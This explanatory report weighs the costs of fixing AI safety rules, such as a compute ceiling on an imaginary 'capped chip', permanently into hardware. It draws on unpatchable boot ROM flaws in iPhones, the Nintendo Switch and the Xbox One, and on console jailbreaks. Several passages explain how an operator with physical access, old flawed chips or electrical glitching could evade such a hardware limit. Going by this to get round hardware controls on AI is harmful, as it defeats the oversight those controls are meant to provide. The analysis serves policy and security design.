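# The cost of unfixable errors when safety rules are burned permanently into hardware

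## What it means to fix a rule in hardware

A rule fixed in hardware is a restriction that a manufacturer builds into a chip and that nobody can alter after the chip leaves the factory. Most restrictions on what a computer may do are in software, which anyone with enough access can rewrite. Some proposals for AI safety would put certain rules into the chips that AI systems run on, so that attackers, the chip's owner and the AI itself cannot change them. Such rules are one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature of an AI chip or its enclosure that reports on or restricts how people use the chip. Not all of these mechanisms are permanent, but mistakes in the permanent ones cannot be fixed.

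Phones, game consoles and computers already contain code and fuses that nobody can change after manufacture, mostly to ensure that they run only software approved by their maker. Their history offers evidence of how well permanent locks hold and what happens when the locked part has an error. The question is when permanence improves a safety rule and when it only preserves a mistake.

This section uses an imaginary AI chip, the capped chip, to distinguish the ideas. The chip counts the arithmetic operations in each job it runs and halts the job when the count reaches a limit.

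### Secure boot

Secure boot is a start-up procedure in which each piece of software checks the next before running it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a typical sequence. When someone switches on an iPhone, the main processor first runs the boot ROM (read-only memory), a small program that the factory builds into the chip. The boot ROM checks Apple's digital signature on a second program, the iBoot bootloader. If the signature is valid, iBoot runs, then checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a check fails, the phone doesn't load the operating system, and its owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

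A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The maker keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the contents of a program. The public key, stored in the boot ROM, can be used to check a signature but not to produce one. Changing a single bit of the program makes the check fail.

Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1997), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, wrote down the logic of such a chain for the personal computer:

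I₀ = True

Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ ∧ Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁)

Here Lᵢ₊₁ is the software at level i+1, Vᵢ is the check that level i performs on it, and ∧ means "and". I is true for a level that is sound. So a level is sound if the level below it is sound and has checked it, and repeating this step leads from the bottom level up to the operating system. The first line, I₀ = True, is an assumption that no check establishes. In the design of Arbaugh and colleagues, it covered the processor, the motherboard and a small part of the start-up code.

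The capped chip would depend on a similar chain. If its counter is a program that the boot ROM checks at start-up, an error in the boot ROM could let somebody load a version with no counter, however carefully the engineers had written the original.

### Why the first stage cannot change

Adding a check on the boot ROM would not remove the assumption, because whatever performed the new check would have to run first, and nothing would check that. Engineers use the term root of trust for the component on which every later check depends. The US standards agency NIST writes in *Roots of Trust* (2016) that these components "must be secure by design" because people trust them inherently. *Immutable Root of Trust (IRT)*, a manual from the chip maker Microchip, also requires the first stage to have unchangeable code.

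The root of trust is fixed because a changeable one would be the obvious thing to attack. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains public catalogues of security weaknesses, explains in *CWE-1326* that an attacker who can modify the root of trust can make the device run any code. It says the best protection is to keep the start-up code and the key in memory that nobody can write to again. Zhao and Lie (2020), in *Is Hardware More Secure than Software?*, add that altering a function built from circuits takes physical access to the device, and that physical tampering is more likely to leave traces. Circuits also tend to do one narrow thing, so an attacker might flip a hardware switch from off to on but could not reprogram it into something else.

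All of this also protects any errors in the code. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry on unpatchable hardware roots of trust, explains that makers can neither repair a flaw in the root's code nor replace a compromised key, so devices stay vulnerable after the flaw becomes public and their owners may have to take them out of service. Replacing them is not always practical. MITRE's *CWE-1329* gives the example of health care, where hospitals can keep equipment running for decades and struggle to replace it.

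MITRE lists both a changeable root of trust and, in *CWE-1310*, boot code that nobody can patch as weaknesses. The two entries conflict less than they seem to, because designers can make most of the boot code patchable, provided that something checks the patches. MITRE notes that part of the checking code will always be "not patchable", so designers can shrink the permanent part but not eliminate it.

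OpenTitan, an open-source design for root-of-trust chips, follows that advice. Its *Secure Boot* specification keeps the ROM as simple as possible because no one can update it. The ROM does minimal setup, checks the signature on the next stage and jumps there. That next stage does more of the work, and the original maker can replace it. A companion specification, *Boot, ROM execution and Patching*, requires the unpatchable ROM to be free of bugs. Keeping the ROM small makes that target more plausible, but the requirement doesn't guarantee that the ROM will meet it.

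### Four degrees of permanence

Between a rule that nobody can ever change and one that the maker can change next week there are several steps.

| Form | Who can change it | How soon | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | Nobody, on an existing chip | Never | Replacing the chip or the whole device |
| eFuse | Whoever has permission to burn more fuses, in one direction only | Usually by the next restart | Little money, but the fuses run out |
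| Signed firmware | Whoever holds the signing key | As fast as the maker can write an update and owners install it | Almost nothing per extra device |
| Respin | The chip's designer and its factory | From about a month to a year in the cases below, for new chips only | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars |

The pattern of a chip's layers determines the contents of its mask ROM. Open Se Cura, an open-source project that Google hosts, describes OpenTitan's mask ROM as "baked" into the metal masks, the stencils a factory uses to print the chip's wiring. If the capped chip's ceiling were in mask ROM, every chip made from the same masks would have the same ceiling for as long as it worked.

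An eFuse is a tiny element on a chip that an electric pulse can switch once, permanently. Makers use eFuses to store keys and settings. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* uses them to keep a one-way record of the oldest software version a device may run. Fuses can also hold small repairs to boot code. OpenTitan proposes a second section of ROM that the maker can correct by burning a signed patch into fuses, with room to redirect at least 32 short stretches of code. Nearly all of this patching is meant to happen at the factory before sale, and OpenTitan's specification advises against relying on repairs in the field. For the capped chip, designers could use fuses to make a ceiling that can only be lowered or one that can only be raised, but they could not change the direction later.

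Firmware is low-level software stored on the device, and the maker can usually replace it with a signed update. But if the signature check is faulty, an attacker can use the same update mechanism to install malicious firmware. Updates also help only the devices that receive them, and Zhao and Lie observe that people are worse at updating the firmware of peripherals such as hard drives than at updating ordinary software.

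A respin is a new version of a chip that corrects the design but leaves every existing chip unchanged. In January 2011 Intel announced a circuit error in a support chip that could cause disk connections to degrade over time. IT Pro's *Sandy Bridge chipset flaw costs Intel* put the cost of repairs and replacements at $700 million and the lost revenue at about $300 million. Intel already had the correction ready when it announced the error. eWeek's *Intel Chipset Design Flaw for 'Sandy Bridge' Chips Will Cost Time, Money* reported that the company planned to ship new chips in February and reach full production by April.

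That error lay in ordinary circuitry. Security flaws in the boot ROM of the RP2350, a small processor that the British company Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024, are a closer parallel to a flawed safety rule. Contestants found them in a public hacking contest that the company ran. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* lists three that a new version of the chip fixed. heise online's *Raspberry Pi has revised the RP2350 microcontroller* describes the revision as a "metal spin", meaning the factory changed only the wiring layers, which is cheaper than redoing the whole chip. CNX Software's *Raspberry Pi RP2350 A4 stepping fixes E9 GPIO Erratum, glitching bugs* (2025) reported the new version in late July 2025, almost a year after the launch. Chips sold in the meantime kept the old boot ROM.

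Respins are normal in the chip industry. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips said their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives an older norm of around 30%, but Siemens changed how it recruits participants in 2024, so the longer decline is less certain than the recent one. The sample is also modest, since only 320 of the Siemens study's 604 participants worked on projects of this type. The figure mostly counts errors that engineers caught before selling anything, in chips far more complicated than a boot ROM, so it is weak evidence of how often a finished boot ROM is faulty. It does show that design teams seldom get a complex chip right at the first attempt, and the more elaborate a permanent safety rule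 is, the closer it comes to the rest of the chip in complexity.

### Rule, mechanism and authority

Putting a rule "in hardware" can mean fixing the text of the rule, the mechanism that enforces it, or the authority to update it. On the capped chip, the text is the number at which jobs must stop. The mechanism is the counter and the circuit that halts a job. The update authority is whoever holds the keys or votes needed to change what the chip enforces, for instance by issuing a new number. A designer can make each one permanent or leave it open to change.

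OpenTitan's start-up code shows that a chip can fix some of the three without fixing the others. The ROM fixes a mechanism, the signature check, and an authority, because it contains the public keys of the Silicon Creator, OpenTitan's term for the organisation that first set up the chip. It does not fix the code of the next stage, which the Silicon Creator may replace at any time. The chip can pass from one owner to another, and each owner can install keys for the later stages, but no owner can displace the Silicon Creator. This arrangement lets a buyer ignore everything previous owners may have done, but it also requires the buyer to trust the Silicon Creator for the life of the chip.

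If the capped chip stores its ceiling in fuses but reads them with updatable firmware, whoever controls the firmware can ignore the ceiling, so making the number permanent achieves very little. The reverse arrangement, in which a permanent counter enforces a number that can be revised, is more useful. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposed design for AI chips, works roughly like this, with protected hardware enforcing rules that the parties can update by an agreed procedure. The restriction then depends on who can authorize updates, since an owner who could set any ceiling at will would not be restricted at all.

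### Four ways to be wrong

Suppose the capped chip's counter misses one type of arithmetic, so jobs that rely on that arithmetic never reach the ceiling. This is an implementation flaw, meaning that the device does not do what its designers intended. An implementation flaw can also make a rule too strict, for example if the counter records some operations twice and halts jobs at half the proper limit. Researchers have found implementation flaws in the boot ROMs of iPhones and the Nintendo Switch. MITRE notes that the Switch's flaw could be fixed only in newly manufactured consoles.

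A rule that was wrong from the start is harder to detect, because engineers test a chip against its specification, and a chip with a badly chosen ceiling will pass. The ceiling might be so low that it halts weather forecasts, or so high that it never limits the AI systems it was meant to limit.

A rule that was right at the start can also become wrong later. If researchers learn to train an equally capable AI system with a tenth of the computing, a computing limit that used to stop dangerous training runs will let them through. Boot code can have a similar problem. OpenTitan's patching specification uses two established signature schemes and leaves out post-quantum signatures, which should withstand attack by future quantum computers, for lack of fuse space and development time. A chip with only the older schemes in its unpatchable ROM would keep accepting their signatures even after someone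 learned to forge them.

The remaining kind of error concerns the update authority, which may be stolen or lost. MITRE's *TID-214* warns that someone who extracts keys from a root of trust may be able to sign malicious firmware that the device will accept. The damage lasts if the key is fixed in the chip. Researchers who studied the Siemens S7-1500, a family of industrial controllers, found that every unit held the same key material in a component that nobody could patch, so a compromise of one unit could affect the whole family. Spare keys offer partial protection. OpenTitan provides several, and if one leaks, the factory can mark it invalid on all later chips but not on those already shipped. Update authority can also be lost when a maker stops supporting its products. MITRE cites network storage devices that attackers drew into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, after the maker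 had stopped supporting some of the models. If the capped chip's maker went bankrupt and its private key was lost, the ceiling would become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Permanence prevents some of these errors but makes others harder to fix. A chip with no update authority has no signing key for a thief to steal and no key-holder for a government to pressure, which is the strongest reason for wanting one. But the only way to fix a faulty counter or a bad ceiling is to replace the chip. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely each error is and how much harm it would do before replacements arrived.

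### Evidence by analogy

The known examples of permanent rules come from phones, consoles and computers, and they apply to AI only by analogy. The mechanism is fairly similar, though. Data centre chips need a root of trust, as phones do, and the industry group CHIPS Alliance publishes a common design for one, Caliptra, for chips in any cloud platform device. An AI chip with a permanent first stage could have the same sort of coding error as a phone.

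The analogy with boot ROMs is weaker for the content of the rule. A phone's boot ROM enforces something like "run only software this company has signed", which requires almost no prediction about the world and can stay sensible for the life of the phone. A ceiling on AI computing depends on a prediction of how much computing a dangerous system will need years after the chip was made. Boot ROMs can show how often engineers build a simple rule incorrectly, but they are much less useful for estimating how often people would choose the wrong ceiling.

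## Flaws in read-only boot code on phones and the Nintendo Switch

Since 2018, researchers have published serious flaws in the boot ROMs of the Nintendo Switch and every iPhone released from 2011 to 2019. These implementation flaws let someone with physical access to the device bypass its signature check.

In all three cases the attack used a recovery mode, a startup mode that lets the maker restore a device whose normal software no longer works. Recovery code has to be in the boot ROM because it must run when everything else has failed. It also has to accept data from outside, so mistakes in it are more dangerous than mistakes in code that only communicates within the chip. A boot ROM without a recovery mode would be simpler and probably safer, but broken devices would be harder to repair.

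### Fusée Gelée

The Switch runs on Nvidia's Tegra X1 processor. The processor's boot ROM contained a buffer overflow, an error in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than it can hold. NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, places the error in the recovery mode.

Kate Temkin, a member of the hobbyist group ReSwitched, found the flaw, named it Fusée Gelée and reported it to Nvidia. Temkin agreed to hold back the details until 15 June 2018 unless somebody else published first. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* reports that another group published in April and that Temkin then released all the details. A third group, fail0verflow, had found the same flaw, and its *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* calls it "so obvious that multiple people have independently discovered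 it".

The flaw was in every Switch sold up to then. Kerr (2018) gives sales of 17.79 million since the launch on 3 March 2017. Nintendo sold 2.92 million of these between January and March 2018 (NE_Brian, 2018, *Nintendo 2017 fiscal year earnings results*), so the total at the end of 2017 was about 14.9 million. Other products had the same boot ROM error, including Google's Pixel C tablet and Nvidia's own Shield media player. An attacker needed physical access to the device while it was starting up and could not exploit the flaw over the internet.

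Nvidia let manufacturers make small corrections to the boot ROM, called ipatches, by burning them into fuses in the factory. At the end of production, the manufacturer burned one more fuse, which marked the device as finished and blocked access to the fuses that held the corrections. After that, nobody could add an ipatch, including Nintendo and Nvidia. Kotaku Australia quotes Temkin as saying that there was no solution for consoles customers already owned, and that people should move to other devices where possible.

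Temkin still thought closing the route was good for security, because otherwise anyone with a powerful enough exploit (a method of using a flaw) could have written their own patches.

Nintendo could still correct new consoles. In July 2018, SciresM, a well-known Switch hacker, reported that some consoles in shops no longer had the flaw, and suspected that Nintendo had used ipatches (*Nintendo reportedly rolling out new more hack proof Switch hardware*, 2018). Ipatches were much cheaper and faster than a respin, and the fix worked on a large scale because the console was still early in its life. Nintendo had sold 157.20 million Switches by 30 September 2026 (Gematsu, *Switch 2 worldwide sales top 26.35 million, Switch tops 157.20 million*, 2026). About 11% of those, 17.79 million, had been sold by the end of March 2018, and the uncorrected consoles sold over the following months add a little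 more.

Nintendo had only indirect measures for the older consoles. SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) suggested that the company might detect altered consoles through a software update and restrict their access to its services. Cisco (2018), which used the same chip in video-conferencing equipment, issued an update that permanently disabled the recovery mode on units its customers already owned. The faulty code was still in the chip, but nobody could reach it, even by going back to older software. Toradex, which sells small computer modules for other companies' products, wrote in *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) that it planned no action, because the flaw mattered only to customers who used secure boot.

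### Checkm8

A researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, which exploits an error in the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips, on 27 September 2019. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes security warnings, classify the error as a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up.

These chips are in every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) adds many iPads, three generations of the Apple Watch, and several models of the iPod touch and Apple TV. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak on iPhone 4S* estimates the total at hundreds of millions of devices. An attacker had to connect the device to a computer and start it in recovery mode. Restarting the device undid any changes the attacker had made to its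 software.

Hatleback and colleagues knew of no practical solution. The only remedy they could guarantee was to replace the device with one that had a different chip. Apple's A12 chip, which went on sale a year before checkm8 became public, did not have the flaw. Apple may already have known about it, or may have removed it by chance while rewriting the code.

Apple was also still selling the iPhone 8, which had the flaw. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) noted that fixing the flaw would require new processor masks and described a fix as unlikely. Apple had not released a corrected iPhone 4 after the previous public boot ROM exploit, in 2010.

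Apple instead changed the software around the flaw. iPhones keep their encryption keys in the Secure Enclave, a separate processor with its own start-up checks. In iOS 14, released in September 2020, Apple made the phone crash deliberately if it had been started in recovery mode and the Enclave then received a request to decrypt the user's data. MacRumors' *First Jailbreak for iOS 14 Limited to Devices With A9(X) Chip* (2020) reported that this protected devices with the A10 or a later chip, with a few exceptions, and delayed the developers of checkra1n, a tool that uses checkm8 to remove Apple's restrictions. *iOS 14.2, iOS 12.4.9, the Updated checkra1n 0.12 Jailbreak*, by the forensic software firm Elcomsoft, later described iOS 14 as a partial fix and noted that a new version of checkra1n officially supported the A10 and gave limited support to the A11.

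The flaw then turned up in Macs. From 2017, Apple put a security chip called the T2 in its Intel-based computers to manage encrypted storage, secure boot and the keyboard, among other things. Apple based the T2 on the A10, so it had the same error. MacRumors' *Apple's T2 Chip Has Unpatchable Security Flaw, Claims Researcher* (2020) reported that an attacker who combined checkm8 with a second flaw could take full control of the chip. This exposed the password the owner typed to unlock their files, though it did not decrypt the files directly. The attacker again needed physical access, for instance through a malicious cable. Newman (2020), in *Apple’s T2 security chip has an unfixable flaw*, concluded that Apple might slow attackers down but could not fix any Mac with a T2.

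Reusing a boot ROM design usually makes sense because engineers have already tested it, but in this case it repeated one mistake across seven generations of phone chips and in another product line.

### Usbliter8

In 2019 Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to buy an iPhone with an A12 or later chip. Anyone who did so at the time bought a phone with a different permanent flaw. On 18 June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit for that flaw, which is in the boot ROM of the A12 and A13.

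The cause was partly a fault in the USB circuit and partly a memory-protection setting that Apple got wrong in the boot ROM. According to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026), the A11 is unaffected because its USB code is safer, and the A14 and later chips are unaffected because their boot ROMs have the right setting. The A12 and A13, which no longer had the checkm8 error, were therefore open to an attack that did not work on the A11. The A13 had an extra defence against memory tampering, which made the attack considerably harder but did not prevent it.

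9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* lists among the affected devices the iPhone XR, XS and 11 families, the second-generation iPhone SE, several iPads, the Apple Watch Series 4 and 5, the HomePod mini speaker and the Studio Display monitor. Paradigm Shift thinks the exploit could also work on the chips in some iPad Pro models but has not built a version for them.

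Many of these devices are old, but the iPhone 11 was still receiving Apple's current software. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips* (2026) reported that the iPhone 11 was the oldest iPhone able to run iOS 26 and that iOS 27 would also support it.

The attacker needs the device and a small piece of extra hardware. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* that this limits widespread abuse but leaves a risk for phones that are seized, stolen or left unattended. Paradigm Shift worked with Apple before publishing, as The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) also notes, but no update could remove the flaw. Paradigm Shift advised owners to move to newer hardware.

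### Time before and after disclosure

The table shows how long each flaw was on the market before it became public, and how long it has been public. The sale dates for the A12 and A13 come from a list that a reader posted under MacRumors' article on usbliter8.

| Flaw and device | First sold | Flaw made public | Years from first sale to disclosure | Years of possible use since, to December 2026 |
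|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusée Gelée, Nvidia Shield TV | 2015 | April 2018 | About 3 | 8.6 |
| Fusée Gelée, Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 1.1 | 8.6 |
| Checkm8, oldest chip (A5) | 2011 | September 2019 | About 8 | 7.2 |
| Checkm8, newest chip (A11) | 2017 | September 2019 | About 2 | 7.2 |
| Usbliter8, iPhone XS (A12) | September 2018 | June 2026 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| Usbliter8, iPhone 11 (A13) | September 2019 | June 2026 | 6.7 | 0.5 |

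The last column is an upper limit for any one device, because owners often retire phones sooner. But the flaws outlast the maker's support. None of the iPhones with the checkm8 flaw can run iOS 26, and MacRumors reports that macOS 26 is the last major version for Intel Macs, the only Macs with a T2 chip. People who keep these devices have a flawed boot ROM and will eventually stop getting security updates for the software that runs on top of it.

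Malwarebytes warned in 2019 that criminals, forensic companies or surveillance firms might have been using checkm8 in secret before it was announced. If so, they could exploit the flaw for part of the eight years between the first A5 chip and the announcement, while owners had no reason to replace their phones.

### What limited the harm

None of the three exploits works remotely, which was the main protection for most phone owners. An attacker must get hold of the phone, as a thief or a police force can, so a criminal on another continent cannot attack a million phones at once. Schneier (2019), in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*, reported the conclusion of an interview with axi0mX that people could use checkm8 to install malware only in very limited circumstances.

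The Secure Enclave protected the data even when an attacker had the phone. Trail of Bits reports that in 2013, without the Enclave in the way, its staff used the earlier boot ROM exploit to get at a user's data by trying one passcode after another. Apple later moved the keys to the Enclave, which limits how quickly anyone can guess passcodes. According to lecture notes from MIT, this design is meant to keep the keys away from the main processor altogether, so that taking over that processor does not reveal them. Trail of Bits says Apple planned for another boot ROM exploit when it designed the Enclave. Neither checkm8 nor usbliter8 breaks the Enclave directly, although Paradigm Shift warns that control of the boot ROM gives an attacker more ways to try. Apple says it has also extended the protection of user data in recovery and other unusual start-up modes as its chips have developed.

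Apple's engineers assumed that the permanent boot code might fail and made sure that its failure would not expose everything. An AI chip could follow the same principle by having a second component, with different code, check the first. The two components would need to be independent enough not to share flaws. Apple's T2 chip was supposed to protect the Mac, but it shared a boot ROM flaw with the iPhone.

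The need for physical access would be much weaker protection for an AI safety rule. It helps protect a phone from strangers, but everyone who bought a Switch had physical access to it, and they were the people Nintendo's lock was supposed to restrict. The capped chip would be in the same position as the Switch, because its limit restricts whoever runs the data centre, and they can spend as long as they like with the hardware. Guards, inspections or tamper-resistant enclosures might make up for some of this, but they are separate measures that somebody has to pay for and maintain.

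The same difference affects which remedies work. Cisco's customers had good reason to install an update that closed the recovery mode, while a Switch owner who wanted to run unofficial software had an incentive to avoid one. Workarounds that depend on the owner's cooperation are therefore of little use when the rule restricts the owner.

Newer chips limited the harm too, but only for people who bought them. An operator who wanted to evade the safety rule would prefer to keep the old, flawed AI chips.

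### What the flaws gave to owners, repairers and forensic firms

Some users found the flaws useful. Switch owners used Fusée Gelée to install Linux and homemade games, and others could use it to run pirated ones. On iPhones and iPads, checkm8 could allow a jailbreak (a way to remove Apple's restrictions) that no later update could block. A MacRumors reader explained the appeal by describing an iPad mini built into the dashboard of a 1981 DeLorean. The reader had jailbroken the tablet so that it unlocked itself and opened the stereo controls whenever somebody turned the car's key.

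The flaw could also let people repair a device without the signing key that only its manufacturer had. Lu (2022), in *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit*, describes reviving a dead Nvidia media player. The device's recovery mode accepted only messages signed by Nvidia, so officially only Nvidia's factories could restore it. Lu restored it at home, using the flaw that ReSwitched had used on the Switch. Until then, the lock had worked as Nvidia intended. The signing rule was sensible when the device was new, but less so seven years later, when it prevented an owner from repairing it.

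Checkm8 gave forensic firms, which extract data from phones for police and other investigators, a tool that Apple could not disable. Elcomsoft's *Forensically Sound checkm8 Based Extraction of iPhone 5s, 6, 6s and SE* calls the exploit ideal for this work because an examiner can copy a phone's contents without altering anything stored on it. The examiner still needs the passcode to decrypt most of the data. Malwarebytes expected law enforcement to value the exploit because it was permanent, but worried that people would therefore have few options if the authorities abused it.

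Checkm8 also helped security researchers, who need phones without the usual restrictions to study iOS. Malwarebytes expected them to use it to find and report other flaws, which Apple could then fix.

In all these cases, the flaw was valuable partly because it was permanent. An exploit for ordinary software loses its value when the maker issues an update, so there is less reason to build a business or a repair method on it. People who found a permanent way around an AI chip's limit could put more money and effort into using it, because they would know it would work for as long as the chips did.

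### What case reports can and cannot show

Apple and Nvidia are among the richest companies in the world and had strong commercial reasons to get their boot ROMs right. Both still shipped flawed boot ROMs, missed the errors for years and could not remove them afterwards. These cases are evidence against any proposal that relies on careful, well-funded developers to write permanent code without errors. Updatable firmware contains flaws too, so the cases show only that errors in permanent code last longer, not that such code is otherwise worse.

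They do not provide a failure rate. A sound boot ROM makes no news, so a collection of published flaws leaves out the successes. It also leaves out flaws that nobody has found and flaws that someone has found and kept secret. If N is the number of boot ROM designs in use, p is the share with a serious flaw, and d is the chance that a given flaw has become public, then

expected number of public flaws = N × p × d

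Counting public reports isn't enough to determine how many designs are faulty. Thirty designs would produce three public flaws if 10% were faulty and every flaw became public, but also if half were faulty and only one flaw in five became public.

The chance of disclosure, d, probably depends a lot on how many people are looking. The Tegra error was in products such as the Shield TV for years, and in older chips before that, but it became public only about a year after Nvidia's chip appeared in a very popular games console. Several groups then found it independently. A boot ROM in an obscure industrial controller might be just as faulty but never attract a hacker. Official records are also incomplete. NIST's *CVE-2019-8900 Detail*, the database entry for checkm8, dates from February 2025, more than five years after the exploit became public, so anyone counting from that database in 2024 would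 have missed one of the best-known boot ROM flaws.

One way to reduce the bias is to follow a single product line from start to finish. The 2010 exploit covered Apple's A4 and earlier chips, checkm8 covered the A5 to A11, and usbliter8 covers the A12 and A13. So all ten generations from the A4 to the A13 have a publicly known boot ROM flaw. One error accounts for seven of those generations, so these are not ten independent failures. Apple's chips also attract an unusual number of researchers, so this record is better evidence of what intense scrutiny can find than of how flawed a typical boot ROM is. AI chips would probably attract at least as much scrutiny if evading their safety rule were worth billions of dollars.

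The A14 and later chips have no publicly known flaw of this kind. They may be sound, since Apple has had three public failures to learn from. But the A14 only came out in 2020, and the errors in the A5 and A12 each took more than seven years to become public. According to TechSpot, even the Xbox One, long considered unhackable, now has a public boot ROM exploit. A few more years without a discovery would be better evidence that Apple's newer boot ROMs have no serious errors, though a flaw could still be found later.

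## How long locked game consoles held

A game console's lock, like the capped chip's limit, restricts the owner, who has a motive to open it and years to try. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) explains that console makers sell the hardware below cost and profit from games, so they treat piracy as a threat to the whole business.

Each console is a long natural trial of its lock. A simple measure of how well the lock held is its survival time, from the console's first sale to the first public break. Survival time depends on the quality of the lock, but also on the number, skill and motivation of the people attacking it.

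### The Xbox One

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in November 2013. Tony Chen, who Microsoft says led the development of its security, explained the design publicly six years later. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) said that hackers had opened every earlier console to pirated games, but that nobody had yet done this to the Xbox One.

According to 3mdeb's account of the talk, the designers treated the owner as the attacker. They trusted only the main chip and assumed that the owner could read or alter everything else, including the disk, the memory and the wires between components. They aimed to make a hack cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that piracy would not be worthwhile. They did not try to stop somebody with a semiconductor laboratory.

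Microsoft also planned for most of its own software to fail. In Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Markus Gaasedelen, the researcher who eventually broke the console, explains that Microsoft could replace every layer of software from the games down to the system firmware, and that breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run the next. The boot ROM was the only critical code without this protection. Microsoft reviewed it heavily and kept it small, at about 19 kilobytes according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

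In 2024 two researchers published an exploit for the replaceable part. De Meo explains in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that it gave users control of the walled-off area where apps run but did not let them play pirated games. Xbox One Research reports in *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) that Microsoft patched the flaw and withdrew the app that the exploit used. But the patch could not undo everything. In crtasm's Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, somebody who had worked on the exploit said that other people had extracted decrypted games, which the exploit's developers had not expected.

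The Xbox One's boot ROM remained unbroken until March 2026, more than twelve years after the console's launch. Gaasedelen then showed at a security conference that disturbing the chip's power supply during start-up could make it malfunction and give an attacker control. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, called this "an impressive feat". Gaasedelen said the attack was impossible to patch.

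### Correct code on a chip that misbehaves

Engineers' mistakes caused the boot ROM flaws in iPhones and the original Switch. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) traces similar cases in consoles, such as modchips (small circuits that owners add to a console to defeat its lock), to implementation errors and to the security architecture. The attack on the Xbox One, by contrast, did not need a bug in the boot code. A commenter who summarised Gaasedelen's talk in crtasm's thread wrote that this code had no bugs at all, though nobody can be certain of that.

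Programmers assume that the processor will carry out every instruction they write. If someone can make it skip one, the device can do the wrong thing even when the code is right. A mathematical proof that the boot code was correct would not have protected the Xbox One unless the proof also covered what the circuits do under electrical stress. Likewise, the capped chip's counter could be designed correctly and still miscount if the operator made the hardware malfunction.

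Microsoft had expected electrical attacks of this type and built in several defences, but it could strengthen them only in new consoles. *Hardening with Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of Microsoft slides, lists protection against such attacks as a feature of the later Xbox One X. A Hacker News commenter reported from the talk that some of this protection was not working properly when the first consoles shipped, and that Microsoft switched it on in later production runs. KitGuru reports that Gaasedelen's attack works only on the 2013 model, not on the Xbox One S, One X or newer Series consoles.

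So the earliest buyers were left with the weakest version of the lock. An AI safety rule would have the same problem if a government required permanent limits in all new AI chips, because the first generation would have the least mature design.

### The PlayStation 2, PlayStation 5 and Switch 2

In September 2026 a modder known as DiscoStarslayer announced that they had recovered the code from the security chip in the first PlayStation 2 consoles. Leong (2026), in *Modder Finally Defeats Sony's Legendary 26-Year-Old PS2 Security Chip*, reports that the work took four years and that a collaborator called Libby helped. The chip controlled the disc drive, enforced regional restrictions and checked memory cards. Its code appears to be unchangeable, since the pair recovered it partly by examining the bare silicon.

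The code in the PlayStation 2's launch chip stayed secret for twenty-six years, but the console's lock failed much sooner. Leong notes that hackers had already bypassed the security of later versions of the console, and Chen's list of consoles opened to piracy includes every model before the Xbox One. People did not need to read the launch chip's code to play copied games.

The PlayStation 5, which Sony launched in November 2020, shows the opposite pattern, in which hackers have repeatedly broken the software and Sony has repeatedly repaired it. *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (TechSpot, 2026) reported a jailbreak called Relapse at the end of September. Sony's next firmware lasted less than three weeks, according to *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель* (Antipov, 2026), although the new exploit did not yet let people extract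 protected game files. *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) was more cautious because the evidence at that point was a video.

Sony then issued four updates in six weeks. VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) reports that as of 3 December the known methods worked only on older firmware, so the flaws must have been in parts that Sony could change. Sony had also paid one hacker $50,000 for reporting a vulnerability, which makes sense when the company can still fix the flaws reported to it.

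The hacker who received the $50,000 later advised anyone who wanted a jailbreak to stop updating. Sony gave players a strong reason to update by telling them they needed the November update to play *Grand Theft Auto 6*. The maker of an AI chip might not have a comparable incentive to offer, because an operator who already has the chips and the software to run on them can do without new software.

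Nintendo's Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025. On 18 October 2026, Sammy Hajhamid published a jailbreak for it that required no hardware changes. Handheld Spot's *The Switch 2 Is Jailbroken, But a Tethered Hack Kills Portability* (2026) reports that users had to repeat the procedure every time they switched the console on. In November, Doolan's *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (2026) reported that Nintendo's latest update had apparently fixed the flaw. Unlike the first Switch's flaw, this one was in software that could be replaced.

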